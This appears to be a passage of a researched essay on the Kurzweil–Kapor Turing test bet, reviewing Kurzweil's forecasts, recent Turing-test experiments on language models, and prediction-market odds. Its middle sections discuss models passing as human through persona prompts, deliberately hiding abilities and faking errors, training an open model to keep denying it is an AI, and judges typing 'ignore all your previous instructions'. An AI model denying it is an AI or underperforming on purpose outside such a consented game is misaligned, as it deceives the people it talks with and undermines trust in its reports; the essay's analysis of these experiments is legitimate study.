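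Searches found no published record of the vote. Kurzweil could easily have misremembered the attendance after twenty-five years, but the core of his story is believable because many people in 2000 did think human-level AI was very distant. Without knowing what the experts were asked, though, nobody can tell whether they rejected his date for the Turing test or for something harder.

His account of what happened next is less reliable. In August 2023 he said that someone had repeated the poll every year and that the consensus of AI experts had come down to 2029. In June 2024 he told Science Friday that "everybody" now expected the milestone within thirty years of his prediction, though Marcus, for one, did not. The expert survey Kurzweil cites in the book dates from 2018 and gives a combined forecast of around 2060. His evidence for 2029 comes from Metaculus, a website where members of the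 public can forecast events, rather than from a poll of AI experts.

### His record with other dates

In the podcast that TWiT summarizes, Kurzweil said he made 147 predictions in 1999 about 2009, and that 86% of them were correct to within one year. That would be about 126 correct predictions. Diamandis also gave the 86% figure in October 2024, but described the margin as 12 to 24 months.

The figure is Kurzweil's own, and such a score depends heavily on who grades the predictions. The grader must decide whether a device that exists but that few people use counts as a hit, and whether to split a paragraph of forecasts into two predictions or six. The one-year allowance also matters, because a prediction for 2009 that came true in 2010 would count as a success. Even if the score is accurate, it covers forecasts made ten years ahead, while his date for the Turing test was thirty years ahead,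 and he did worse over longer periods. He missed the date he gave in 1999 for a cheap computer that matches the brain, and the skeptical blogger who reviewed his predictions for 2019 found many of them badly wrong.

Kurzweil has also predicted dates for two medical advances. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, the year he turned 76. He also predicts what he calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's life expectancy for every year that passes. In March 2024 he said that diligent people could reach it by 2029. In June he gave a range of 2029 to 2035, and by October his estimate was about 2032.

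That forecast slipped by three years within a few months, but his date for AI did not change. This could be a good sign, because it suggests that he revises a date when progress disappoints him and saw no need to do so for AI. It also shows that his confident dates can be wrong, and that the law of accelerating returns does not make them all equally reliable. He told Thompson that work on the human body goes more slowly because people worry about the risks and insist on tests.

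### Whether language models confirm the schedule

Kurzweil sees language models as a sign that he was right. At South by Southwest, he said they had arrived a year or two earlier than he expected. Few people who were forecasting human-level AI in 1999 can still defend the date they gave then. Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date through long periods when most of the field found it absurd.

Other forecasts have moved toward his. Kurzweil reports that the Metaculus consensus was between the 2040s and the 2050s when he was writing early drafts of the book. By May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, it had reached 2029, and it later fell as low as 2026. He joked that this put him "in the *slow*-timelines camp". According to Diamandis, Musk predicted in October 2024 that AGI would arrive in 2025.

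The change in forecasters' opinion supports Kurzweil's date less than it seems to. Forecasters brought their dates forward because of what language models could do, so the models and the forecasts are largely the same evidence. Metaculus has also run questions with easier and harder definitions of AGI, and forecasters can agree with Kurzweil on a year without having the same event in mind. An earlier predicted date also doesn't prove that a later one is safe. The year that Diamandis attributed to Musk passed without general agreement that AGI had arrived.

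Kurzweil also cites experts' misjudgments of particular problems. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who studies AI and the brain at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and estimated that it was at least two decades away. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it. Kurzweil concludes that a task seems uniquely human until a machine performs it, and then seems unimportant. Poggio's mistake is a striking example and a fair warning to skeptics, but Kurzweil chose it, and optimists have made equally large mistakes in the other direction.

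It is less clear whether the models arrived for the reasons he gave. In 2005, according to AI Impacts, he expected the software to follow from brain scans and brain models that were improving exponentially. Developers instead trained language models on text, without needing a map of the brain's language regions. The book comes close to saying so when it lists, as a key advantage of the connectionist approach, that it "allows you to solve problems without understanding them".

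In 1992 Kurzweil wrote that the organization of a machine's resources mattered at least as much as their size. By 2024 he had changed his view. When Thompson asked him that year whether language models had taught us anything about the brain, he answered that the brain uses different methods in different regions and that "we actually don't need that". He said that the number of connections mattered and that "it doesn't really matter how they're organized". He put GPT-4 at 400 billion connections, expected its successors to have a trillion or more, and thought this was almost enough to perform like a brain.

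His earlier figures do not support that threshold. In 2002 he put the number of connections in the brain at 100 trillion, a hundred times as many as in a model with a trillion. The gap may not mean much, because a connection in a language model is only loosely comparable to one between neurons. But if a model can converse like a person with a hundredth of the connections, something about its training or design must make up the difference.

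Algorithms account for a large part of recent progress in AI. According to Wink's notes, Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer* describes the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as a major breakthrough. Kurzweil told Thompson that researchers had known how to build large language models "years ago" and were waiting for cheaper computing. But they could not have been waiting to build transformer-based models before 2017.

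Kurzweil told Diamandis that software had progressed as much as hardware, which would mean that his graph leaves out half of the improvement. Diamandis then quoted Musk's estimate that computing and algorithms together improve a hundredfold each year. Kurzweil said this was about right for language models, though he seemed to be comparing current models with those from two years earlier. A hundredfold gain takes 6.6 doublings. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every 16 months, cheaper hardware supplies 0.75 of a doubling in one year and 1.5 in two, so most of the gain must have come from better algorithms and from companies spending more.

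Kurzweil would probably reply that he was right about the two things that mattered most. He could say that neural networks do imitate the brain, "at least roughly", as he puts it in the book, and that they were useless until computing became cheap. The first point is a weak defense of the plan in his 2002 essay, because that plan depended on detailed brain scans, and Rosenblatt's Perceptron already had the same likeness without them. His 1999 book offers a better defense, because it also mentioned training large networks until they could understand language and read for themselves.

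The second point is strong, because a better algorithm could not have produced GPT-4 on the computers of 1999. Researchers also find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and cheaper computing lets them run more. Kurzweil can therefore claim some credit even for progress in software. But his graph shows only when such experiments would become affordable. The 2029 date also depended on a guess about how many experiments researchers would need before a machine could pass the test.

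## Turing tests of language models, measured against the bet's rules

In June 2014, five chatbots competed at the Royal Society in London in a contest organized by the University of Reading. Thirty judges held five-minute text conversations in which they compared a program with a hidden person. Computer Weekly's *Turing Test 2014 marks historic milestone in artificial intelligence* (2014) reports that only Eugene Goostman exceeded the 30% pass mark. According to Communications of the ACM, the program, which posed as a boy from Odessa, fooled ten judges. Ten was the smallest number that could pass, since nine out of thirty is exactly 30%.

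In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the organizers called the result a historic milestone. Kevin Warwick, the professor who presented the result, argued that it deserved more credit than earlier claims because the judges could talk about anything, the contest included more side-by-side comparisons than any before it, and outsiders verified the outcome.

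When Kurzweil refused to claim victory, he objected to Goostman's boy persona and to the short conversations. He also wrote that Goostman repeated itself word for word and was about typical of the chatbots of the day, and that he had seen better. He partly blamed Turing for leaving the rules open.

Kurzweil also quoted his 2005 warning about premature claims, where he had added that a machine would pass long before most people agreed that one had. That prediction matters more now than it did in 2014. Goostman was a weak program and the skeptics were right about it, but Kurzweil also expected some skeptics to keep rejecting machines that deserved to pass.

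### Judges who chose the machine

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began testing language models on human judges in 2023, when both were at the University of California San Diego. In their first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), each judge talked with one hidden partner and decided whether it was a person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In a similar 2024 study, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and the newer GPT-4o 77% of the time.

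A judge with only one partner can compare it only with a general idea of how people write. The online game *Human or Not?* had the same weakness. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* that more than 1.5 million people played it in two-minute chats and identified bots correctly only 60% of the time.

In their 2025 study, Jones and Bergen gave each judge two partners, a person and a machine, on a split screen. The judge could question both for up to five minutes and then had to choose the human. The 284 participants (126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific) took turns as judges and as hidden humans. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The researchers delayed the machines' replies based on message length so that judges could not identify a machine by speed alone.

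GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, meaning that judges chose it over the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56%. Both models wrote in a persona. GPT-4o, which had no persona in this study, won 21%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges could recognize a poor machine, and the judges usually did.

The students did better than the Prolific workers. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 69% of games and LLaMa in 45%, compared with 76% and 65% for the workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could question each other about campus slang and lunch spots. The bet's judges must not know the foils, but the committee could give them a similar advantage by choosing judges and foils from the same town or profession.

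### What the persona prompt did

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave every language model written instructions (a prompt) saying that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The prompt also included recent news and details that real participants would know, such as how much the study paid. For some games, the researchers added a persona to the prompt, telling the model to write as an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and gives very short replies.

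Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. The persona mostly suppressed the long, polite, well-informed answers that people associate with chatbots, and did not make either model more intelligent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own. This is a small obstacle for Kurzweil's side, because the bet's rules do not prohibit a developer from writing the persona instructions.

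The model's persona, a teenager who answers in five words, resembles Goostman's boy from Odessa because both give the judge an innocent reason for thin replies. Jones and Bergen argue that such tricks cannot explain the whole result. They say a machine can lose for a superficial reason, but to win half its games it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This is a fair reply, though it assumes that the people were a strong comparison. Nobody had told the human participants how to seem human, and Jones and Bergen concede that these participants might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

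Few judges asked difficult questions. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning. Judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or told the machine to ignore all its previous instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that these judges may simply have been more skillful than the rest.

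Questions about the weather and human experience tended to be the least useful for telling the human from the machine. Kapor had expected experience to be the machine's weak point, but the models had been trained on a great deal of writing about being in love and feeling the wind on one's face. The most accurate verdicts often relied on what a partner did not know. Some judges correctly identified the human as the partner who did not know something "that any AI should know", so a machine has to hide some of its knowledge to pass.

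Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with conversations of exactly 15 minutes. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, so judges still could not reliably tell either model from the human. ELIZA won 17%.

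The best evidence on the effect of extra time comes from LLaMa, because the model, the persona prompt and the recruiting platform stayed the same. Its win rate among Prolific workers was 65% in five-minute games and 56% in fifteen-minute games. ELIZA's win rate also fell, from 27% to 17%. These drops suggest that more time helps judges, but with about 150 LLaMa games in each experiment, its nine-point drop could be due to chance. The judges in the later study may also have had more practice with chatbots.

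### Why other researchers caught the machine

Temtsin and colleagues ran a stricter test and got nearly the opposite result. They argued that the studies in which a model passed had not followed Turing's instructions, and they let judges question a person and GPT-4 Turbo with no time limit. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports that judges identified the machine in 97% of cases. Only one participant got it wrong, which implies a sample of roughly 30 to 40 people. The paper also describes a test by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría in which judges talked on WhatsApp for about seven minutes and identified ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten.

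Rahimov and colleagues credit the longer conversations for the 97%. The extra time probably helped, but the model was also different. GPT-4 Turbo came out before GPT-4o, which Jones and Bergen's judges caught 79% of the time in five minutes when it had no persona. The gap between 79% and 97% is much smaller than the gap between either figure and GPT-4.5's result. The two studies do not contradict each other, because an older model can fail a strict test while a newer one with a good persona passes a looser one. Neither study shows how GPT-4.5 would have done under Temtsin's rules.

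Rahimov and colleagues tested the same model in an easy version and a harder version of the test to isolate the effect of the test itself. In the easy version, the judge, a paid online worker, chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always a machine. In the harder version, the judge had five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. The judge and that person had first passed a short quiz on their roles, and both earned a bonus if the judge was right.

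The harder test raised the judges' accuracy from 68% to 93% when the model had only basic instructions, and from 44% to 71% when it had a persona. Each of the four groups had only 29 to 41 judges, and too many features changed at once to tell which mattered most. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, about 400 times smaller than the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen tested. With a persona, it still fooled 23 of 41 judges in the easy test, so passing a two-minute test can mean little.

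Rahimov and colleagues also criticize Jones and Bergen's design. Participants switched between judging and answering, which may have confused them, and they earned no bonus for a correct verdict. Judges chose ELIZA, a program about sixty years old, as the human in nearly a quarter of games. Rahimov and colleagues think a machine should never score above 50% in a proper test, because it can't be more human than a person.

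Jones and Bergen have a good answer to this last point. A judge compares each partner with an idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a particular person does. Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. But this answer also supports the complaint about the judges, because people who better understand what machines can do would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. The bet's committee can appoint such people.

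### Newer models and better-informed judges

A Finnish experiment from May 2026 used one of the newest models and the longest sessions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because models train on far less Finnish than English. Each of 36 participants wrote questions to a hidden person and the model, saw both answers together and judged which was human. In their final judgments, 17 participants correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and three were undecided.

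The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, compared with the bet's two hours, but participants answered someone else's questions while they waited and asked only about five of their own. With each question, the model received the length of the human's answer so that it could match it, which Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge may have helped it. The sample is also small. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, the result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 68%.

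The judges' main mistake was to take colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They did so in 23 verdicts, only two of which were correct. In most of these cases, the model had written the more colloquial answer, following a persona it had helped to create. The researchers had asked a model to propose the instructions and then used them almost unchanged. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal history or probed the known weaknesses of language models.

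An earlier test among rock climbers gave a result more favorable to Kapor. Segersven and Henttonen report that the model knew the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers noticed this because they knew both from experience. Jones and Bergen's judges were mostly asking strangers about feelings that everyone has and that many people have written about. A judge with a specialist's experience may therefore learn more from Kapor's kind of question than an ordinary judge does.

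Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the researchers, drawing on ten years of private messages. They asked the researcher's friends and colleagues to identify the real person in chats of up to ten minutes. The judges correctly identified the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also barred personal questions that would have revealed the answer immediately.

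The bet's judges will not know the person a machine claims to be, so this part of the task will be easier for the machine. The experiment also suggests that a developer could give the machine a real person's messages, so that it could use that person's already consistent life story instead of the fictional one Kurzweil thought it would need.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked whether people fail to spot machines because the text contains no clues or because they miss the clues. More than 3,800 people read pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and tried to tell them apart. The researchers scored the readers' sensitivity to the difference on a scale where zero means guessing. When people looked for the machine's answer, sensitivity fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. When they looked for the human's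 answer, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27, still slightly better than guessing.

The answers did contain clues, because a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation, typing errors and repetition separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 was also much better than people at telling them apart, with a sensitivity of about 2. The bet's rules probably prevent a judge from pasting messages into a detector, but a judge could learn what to look for. A developer who knew the same clues could tell the machine to make typing errors. The participants also read prepared answers and could not ask follow-up questions.

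Two other experiments from 2026 are less like the bet. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four, then asked everyone to pick out all the humans. Participants sometimes mistook a model for a person. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, judges took real people for human in up to 87% of English dialogues, while every AI speech system scored well below 50%. The bet excludes voice, so poor performance in speech will not hurt a machine's chances. The same researchers found that experience mattered more than age or other demographic traits in telling people from machines. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage for judges who often used chatbots, so it is unclear how much better a panel of experienced users would do.

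### The experiments beside the bet

None of these experiments comes close to the bet's rules on every count. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, and tests judged by experts in AI or psychology, as future work. Searches found no published experiment in which experts questioned a current model for that long in a live text conversation.

| Test | Duration | Candidates | Judges | Verdict | Pass mark |
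|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bet | Two hours per candidate | One machine, three people | Three, chosen by a committee | Human or machine for each candidate, plus a ranking | Two of three judges say human, and the median rank equals or beats two foils |
| University of Reading, 2014 | Five minutes | One machine, one person | 30 | Human or machine | Fools more than 30% of judges |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 and 2024 | Five minutes | One | Online participants | Human or machine | Called human about half the time; the rate for real people as a comparison |
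| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | Up to five minutes for both | One machine, one person | 284 students and online workers | Choose the human | Win rate not significantly below 50% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer version | 15 minutes for both | One machine, one person | 205 online workers | Choose the human | Win rate not significantly below 50% |
| Temtsin and colleagues, 2025 | No limit | One machine, one person | Roughly 30 to 40 | Choose the human | Deceives as well as a man who imitates a woman |
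| Rahimov and colleagues, harder test | Five minutes for both | One machine, one person | 60 online workers | Say which is which | No fixed mark; 50% is chance |
| Di Maio and colleagues, 2026 | Three minutes | Three others in a group chat | 17 people and 19 models | Pick out every human | None |
| Segersven and Henttonen, 2026 | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | One machine, one person | 36 | Choose the human | Accuracy not significantly different from chance |
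| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | No conversation | Two written answers | 3,824 | Choose the human's or the machine's answer | None |
| Wellyanto and colleagues, 2026 | Up to ten minutes | The system and one person | 20 friends and colleagues | Choose the real person | None |

Several of these pass marks are easier to meet in a weak experiment. If a machine passes whenever judges do not do significantly better than chance, a small sample or bored judges make a pass more likely. Jones and Bergen guard against this by including ELIZA. The bet's three judges are too few to show statistical significance, but the machine needs positive votes from them, so their indifference does not automatically help it.

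### What a 73% win rate would mean under the bet

Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one of their two partners was human and had to choose between them, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This win rate is not the chance that one of the bet's judges would call it human, even apart from the bet's longer interviews. A judge in the study could find both partners unconvincing and still give the machine a win. The bet's judges give a separate verdict on each candidate, so they can reject a machine they find unconvincing.

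A simple model shows how much the verdict format matters. Suppose that judges give each candidate a score for humanness, that people's scores follow a bell curve, and that the machine's scores follow a curve of the same width with a higher average. If the machine outscores a randomly chosen person 73% of the time, its average must be about 0.87 standard deviations higher. The chance that a judge calls it human then depends on how strict the judge is:

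| How the judge decides | Chance of calling this machine human |
|---|---|
| Suspicious: accepts only 30% of real people as human | 63% |
| Accepts half of real people as human | 81% |
| Labels only the least human of four candidates a machine | 92% |

The same performance could therefore produce quite different votes under the bet. In this model, a 73% win rate may even understate the machine's chances, because a judge who knows there is only one machine could mistake any of three people for it.

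The model assumes, however, that the machine would seem just as human to the bet's judges after two hours as it did to students and online workers after five minutes. That is the part for which there is least evidence. In the 15-minute study, each judge sent about 11 messages to each partner. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would contain about 88. Suppose that every message has a 2% chance of exposing the machine, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* messages is then 0.98*ⁿ*:

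- after 4 messages, as in a typical five-minute game, 92%
- after 11 messages, 80%
- after 88 messages, 17%

The 2% is an invented figure, and the risk may not build up this way. A machine that has handled ten questions about its childhood may handle the next ten just as well, and Jones and Bergen found that judges in the 15-minute study were no more accurate in games with more messages. But a long interview allows questions that a short one does not, such as asking again about a detail from an hour earlier to see whether the story has changed. A rare flaw could also determine the result of a two-hour test, even if it would not affect a five-minute one.

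## Who is expected to win, and why ability alone may not settle it

In a two-hour interview, a judge can look for things that a candidate does too well. Most people asked to multiply 347 by 86 will refuse, reach for a calculator, or take a minute and give an answer near the correct 29,842. A machine that gives the exact answer at once may lose that judge's vote, even if it has talked convincingly about its childhood.

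Kurzweil accepted this in his 2024 book, writing that a program that passes will have to "make itself appear far less intelligent" in many areas, and that one that solved any math problem instantly would fail. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), a collection of podcast interviews, he mentions a friend who spent four days comparing two books. A language model did the job in 40 seconds, and better in her opinion, so any judge would know it wasn't a person.

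### Hiding ability

A machine's speed is the easiest thing to hide, because a developer can delay its replies. Imitating human error is not much harder. Turing wrote in 1950 that a machine programmed for the imitation game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the interrogator.

Imitating a person's knowledge is more difficult. Suppose the machine poses as a nurse from Leeds. She should know drug doses and local bus routes, half remember some school French, and know nothing about Byzantine coins. The machine has to guess what she wouldn't know, make the mistakes she would make, and repeat them if the judge returns to the subject an hour later. Claiming to know nothing would look as suspicious as knowing too much, because a nurse should know about nursing.

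The machine also has to keep up a human life story through nine interviews in a session of three trials, or 18 hours of conversation. The rules do not specify whether judges may compare notes before they vote. If they may, the machine needs one biography for all of them; otherwise it could tell each judge a different one. Consulting a biography written in advance would help it keep the facts consistent, but not necessarily the personality. In the TWiT interview, Kurzweil said AI could not quite maintain a consistent personality yet.

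To pass as human, a more capable model has to hide more of its abilities, but it should also be better at working out which ones to hide. Kurzweil concludes that because a machine must hide abilities to pass, one that can pass will be far beyond the best humans in most fields. That doesn't strictly follow, because a machine of ordinary ability would have less to hide. But it is a reasonable description of language models, which can already recall far more facts than any one person.

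### Machines trained to be honest

Companies generally want their chatbots to admit to being chatbots, and somebody in the bet's test is sure to ask. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. It encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical and thoughtful person and to approach questions about its own existence with curiosity. Under the constitution, Claude should also never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely.

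Such a judge may not be asking *sincerely*, however, because the judges will have agreed to a game in which they know that one of the four candidates is a machine and that all four may lie. An actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark deceives nobody, and a company could view its model's answers the same way while still expecting honesty elsewhere.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have already posed as a 19-year-old in Jones and Bergen's experiments, with written instructions but no special training. If a company's newest model refused to pose as a human, Kurzweil's side could use one with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, and train it to stay in character. Honesty training is therefore a serious obstacle for an ordinary chatbot, but much less of one for a machine prepared for the bet.

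Even if an AI system is capable of passing the test, someone has to want to prepare it for the test. A company gains little from publicity about its product spending 18 hours persuading people it is human, and the preparation could be expensive if the judges are good. Kurzweil works at Google, which makes the Gemini models, so he is better placed than most people to find a willing developer.

### The letter and the spirit of the bet

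Traders on the prediction site Manifold have argued about what should happen if nobody trains an AI to lie as much as the test requires. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one trader predicts that no one ever will, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet. The same commenter recalls an opposing view, that Kapor would betray the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory on the grounds that an obviously superhuman AI was not "dumb enough" to pass.

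Kurzweil's own words give some support to judging the bet by its spirit. When he reposted *A Wager on the Turing Test* in 2020, the summary at the top said the bet was about whether "artificial intelligence will be achieved by 2029" and did not mention imitation. The Daily Dot reported that in 2014 he told readers the test, with the right rules, was the right way to assess human-level intelligence. If the two men were betting on intelligence, it would be odd for Kapor to win because the machine was too intelligent to pass as human.

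The Manifold commenter replies that Kapor's essay is specifically about how hard it is to imitate a human being. Turing also knew that his test was biased against machines, and on this view the bias is deliberate because it removes all doubt about a machine that passes. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, likewise takes Turing to mean that passing is enough to show intelligence, but that an "overly honest AGI" could be intelligent and still fail.

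The letter of the rules is a much better basis than their spirit for deciding who gets the money. Kurzweil prepared the rules, and they describe the machine as an "imposter" that the judges try to unmask. He wrote in 2002 that a machine would need an invented past and more than human intelligence to pass, so he can't easily claim that this requirement surprised him. The spirit matters more for learning from the result, because a loss for this reason would be almost no evidence of how intelligent machines had become.

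Kurzweil could try to use the amendment clause, which lets the two men change rules that conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence. He might argue that failing a machine for being too clever conflicts with that intent. But it is hard to see what he would change. If the machine could admit what it was, the judges would have nothing left to decide, and a set of exams in law, physics and poetry would not be a Turing test. The committee could probably use its ordinary powers to help the machine in smaller ways, such as adding a standard delay to every reply or banning arithmetic questions.

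Kapor also has no reason to agree to an amendment, since he wins if nothing happens. Kurzweil's chances would be better if Kapor were unavailable and the committee decided instead. Both men will be about 80 when the bet ends, so this is a real possibility.

Kurzweil and Kapor could also settle the bet without a test. Kapor might concede if he became convinced that an AI could pass, even if no developer had entered one. Kurzweil might concede if he could not find a company willing to lend a machine. Another trader in the Manifold discussion thinks a concession is the most likely way for the bet to end. A concession by Kapor would fit Kurzweil's expectation, repeated to TWiT, that by 2029 everyone will believe machines have passed. But Kapor's essay gives him good grounds for insisting on the full interviews.

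### Odds on the bet

Forecasters disagree widely about who will win. Barnett's question on Metaculus has been open since May 2020, and Manifold has run at least three markets on the same outcome. The main one belongs to Daniel Reeves and had 985 traders by June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gives November 2025 prices for two of the three markets, and *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gives the combined forecast of 525 people from a few weeks earlier.

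| Date | Forecast | Chance of a pass by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Manifold, main market | 58% |
| July 2025 | Manifold, market on the announced winner | 60% |
| October 30, 2025 | Metaculus, question by Barnett | 85% |
| November 2025 | Manifold, main market | 52% |
| November 2025 | Manifold, a third market | 55% |
| June 2026 | Accrue, main Manifold market | 54% |

Searches found no later figure for Metaculus. On Manifold the main market barely moved between November 2025 and June 2026.

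Different terms do not explain much of the gap of about 30 points. Barnett's title is about whether an AI will complete the test in the Kurzweil and Kapor bet, so a headline about some other test should not count. One of the Manifold markets pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil won, and its description rules out every other Turing test. If anything, that wording could slightly favor Kurzweil, because the foundation might announce his victory if Kapor conceded, without any machine having completed the test.

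*AGI When?* has a much looser condition. It is a market on the year in which an AI exists that is *capable* of passing a high-quality, adversarial test, whether or not anybody holds one. A commenter added up its probabilities for 2025 through 2029 and got only 62%. Dropping the need for an actual session seems to have added just a few points, though the comparison is rough because the comment is undated and the market also allows tests other than the bet's.

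Metaculus' own forecasts differ by nearly as much. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 10, 2029 in October 2025, with the middle half of the forecast running from November 2026 to October 2033. That puts the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 at roughly 55%, close to Manifold's figure for the bet and far from 85%. The question had 175 forecasters, a third as many as Barnett's. Its test may be somewhat stricter than the bet's, whose judges need not be experts, but the bet also requires someone to call a session, supply a machine and get it to meet two conditions.

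The 85% forecast therefore looks too high. Some forecasters may have predicted that AI would be good enough to pass the test but given little thought to whether anyone would enter one. Others may have made a forecast years ago and never revisited it.

Manifold's prices are not especially reliable either. Its traders use play money, and someone who thought in June 2026 that the true chance was 85% could expect a return of about 14% a year for buying at 54% and waiting until the end of 2029. Many would rather bet on something that ends next month. In November 2025, moreover, traders gave a 56% chance that the main market would go above 80% by the end of 2026. If so, its price in the other 44% of cases would have to average about 16% to justify the 52% at which it stood:

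0.56 × 80% + 0.44 × 16% ≈ 52%

Both prices could be right only if traders expected nearly decisive news within 14 months, more than three years before the deadline. Traders probably set at least one of the prices carelessly.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's wider claim is much more widely shared than it used to be. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, which means in 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a machine that knows only the physics of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. Almost no educated human could pass it, so his standard for AGI seems much harder to meet than the one in Kurzweil's email to Marcus.

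Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, uses a milestone much closer to Kurzweil's. His "minimal AGI" is a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He has long given about a 50% chance that such a system will exist by 2028. Kurzweil would still be right if it arrived a year later, in 2029.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts even earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even if it could hire the best people in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They start from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates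 AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, is very wide for the main support of such a precise date. A machine that replaces AI researchers would also not necessarily be able to do what every educated person can. It might gain those abilities quickly if a few thousand such machines worked on the problem without rest, but that is an inference about what would happen after the milestone.

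Recent forecasts of AI have more often been too cautious than too bold. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading "six months" from them as six to 18. The same adjustment would change Hassabis's forecast of two to three years to between 2028 and 2035. This is only a rough guide, because errors over 18 months may not apply to a forecast about a machine that can discover relativity.

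Some people in the industry think AI has already reached human level. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that personally he thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, including ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Because the score depends so much on the surrounding software, it is hard to say whether the model itself has reached human level, though a user with the right software would get the higher score.

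### Marcus's criteria

Marcus has at least written down what would change his mind. In May 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, Kurzweil's year, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, list the five criteria, of which AI would have to meet three:

- watch a movie and explain its characters, conflicts and motives
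- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the wager next to the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Musk had not replied when the article appeared, so no one appointed judges.

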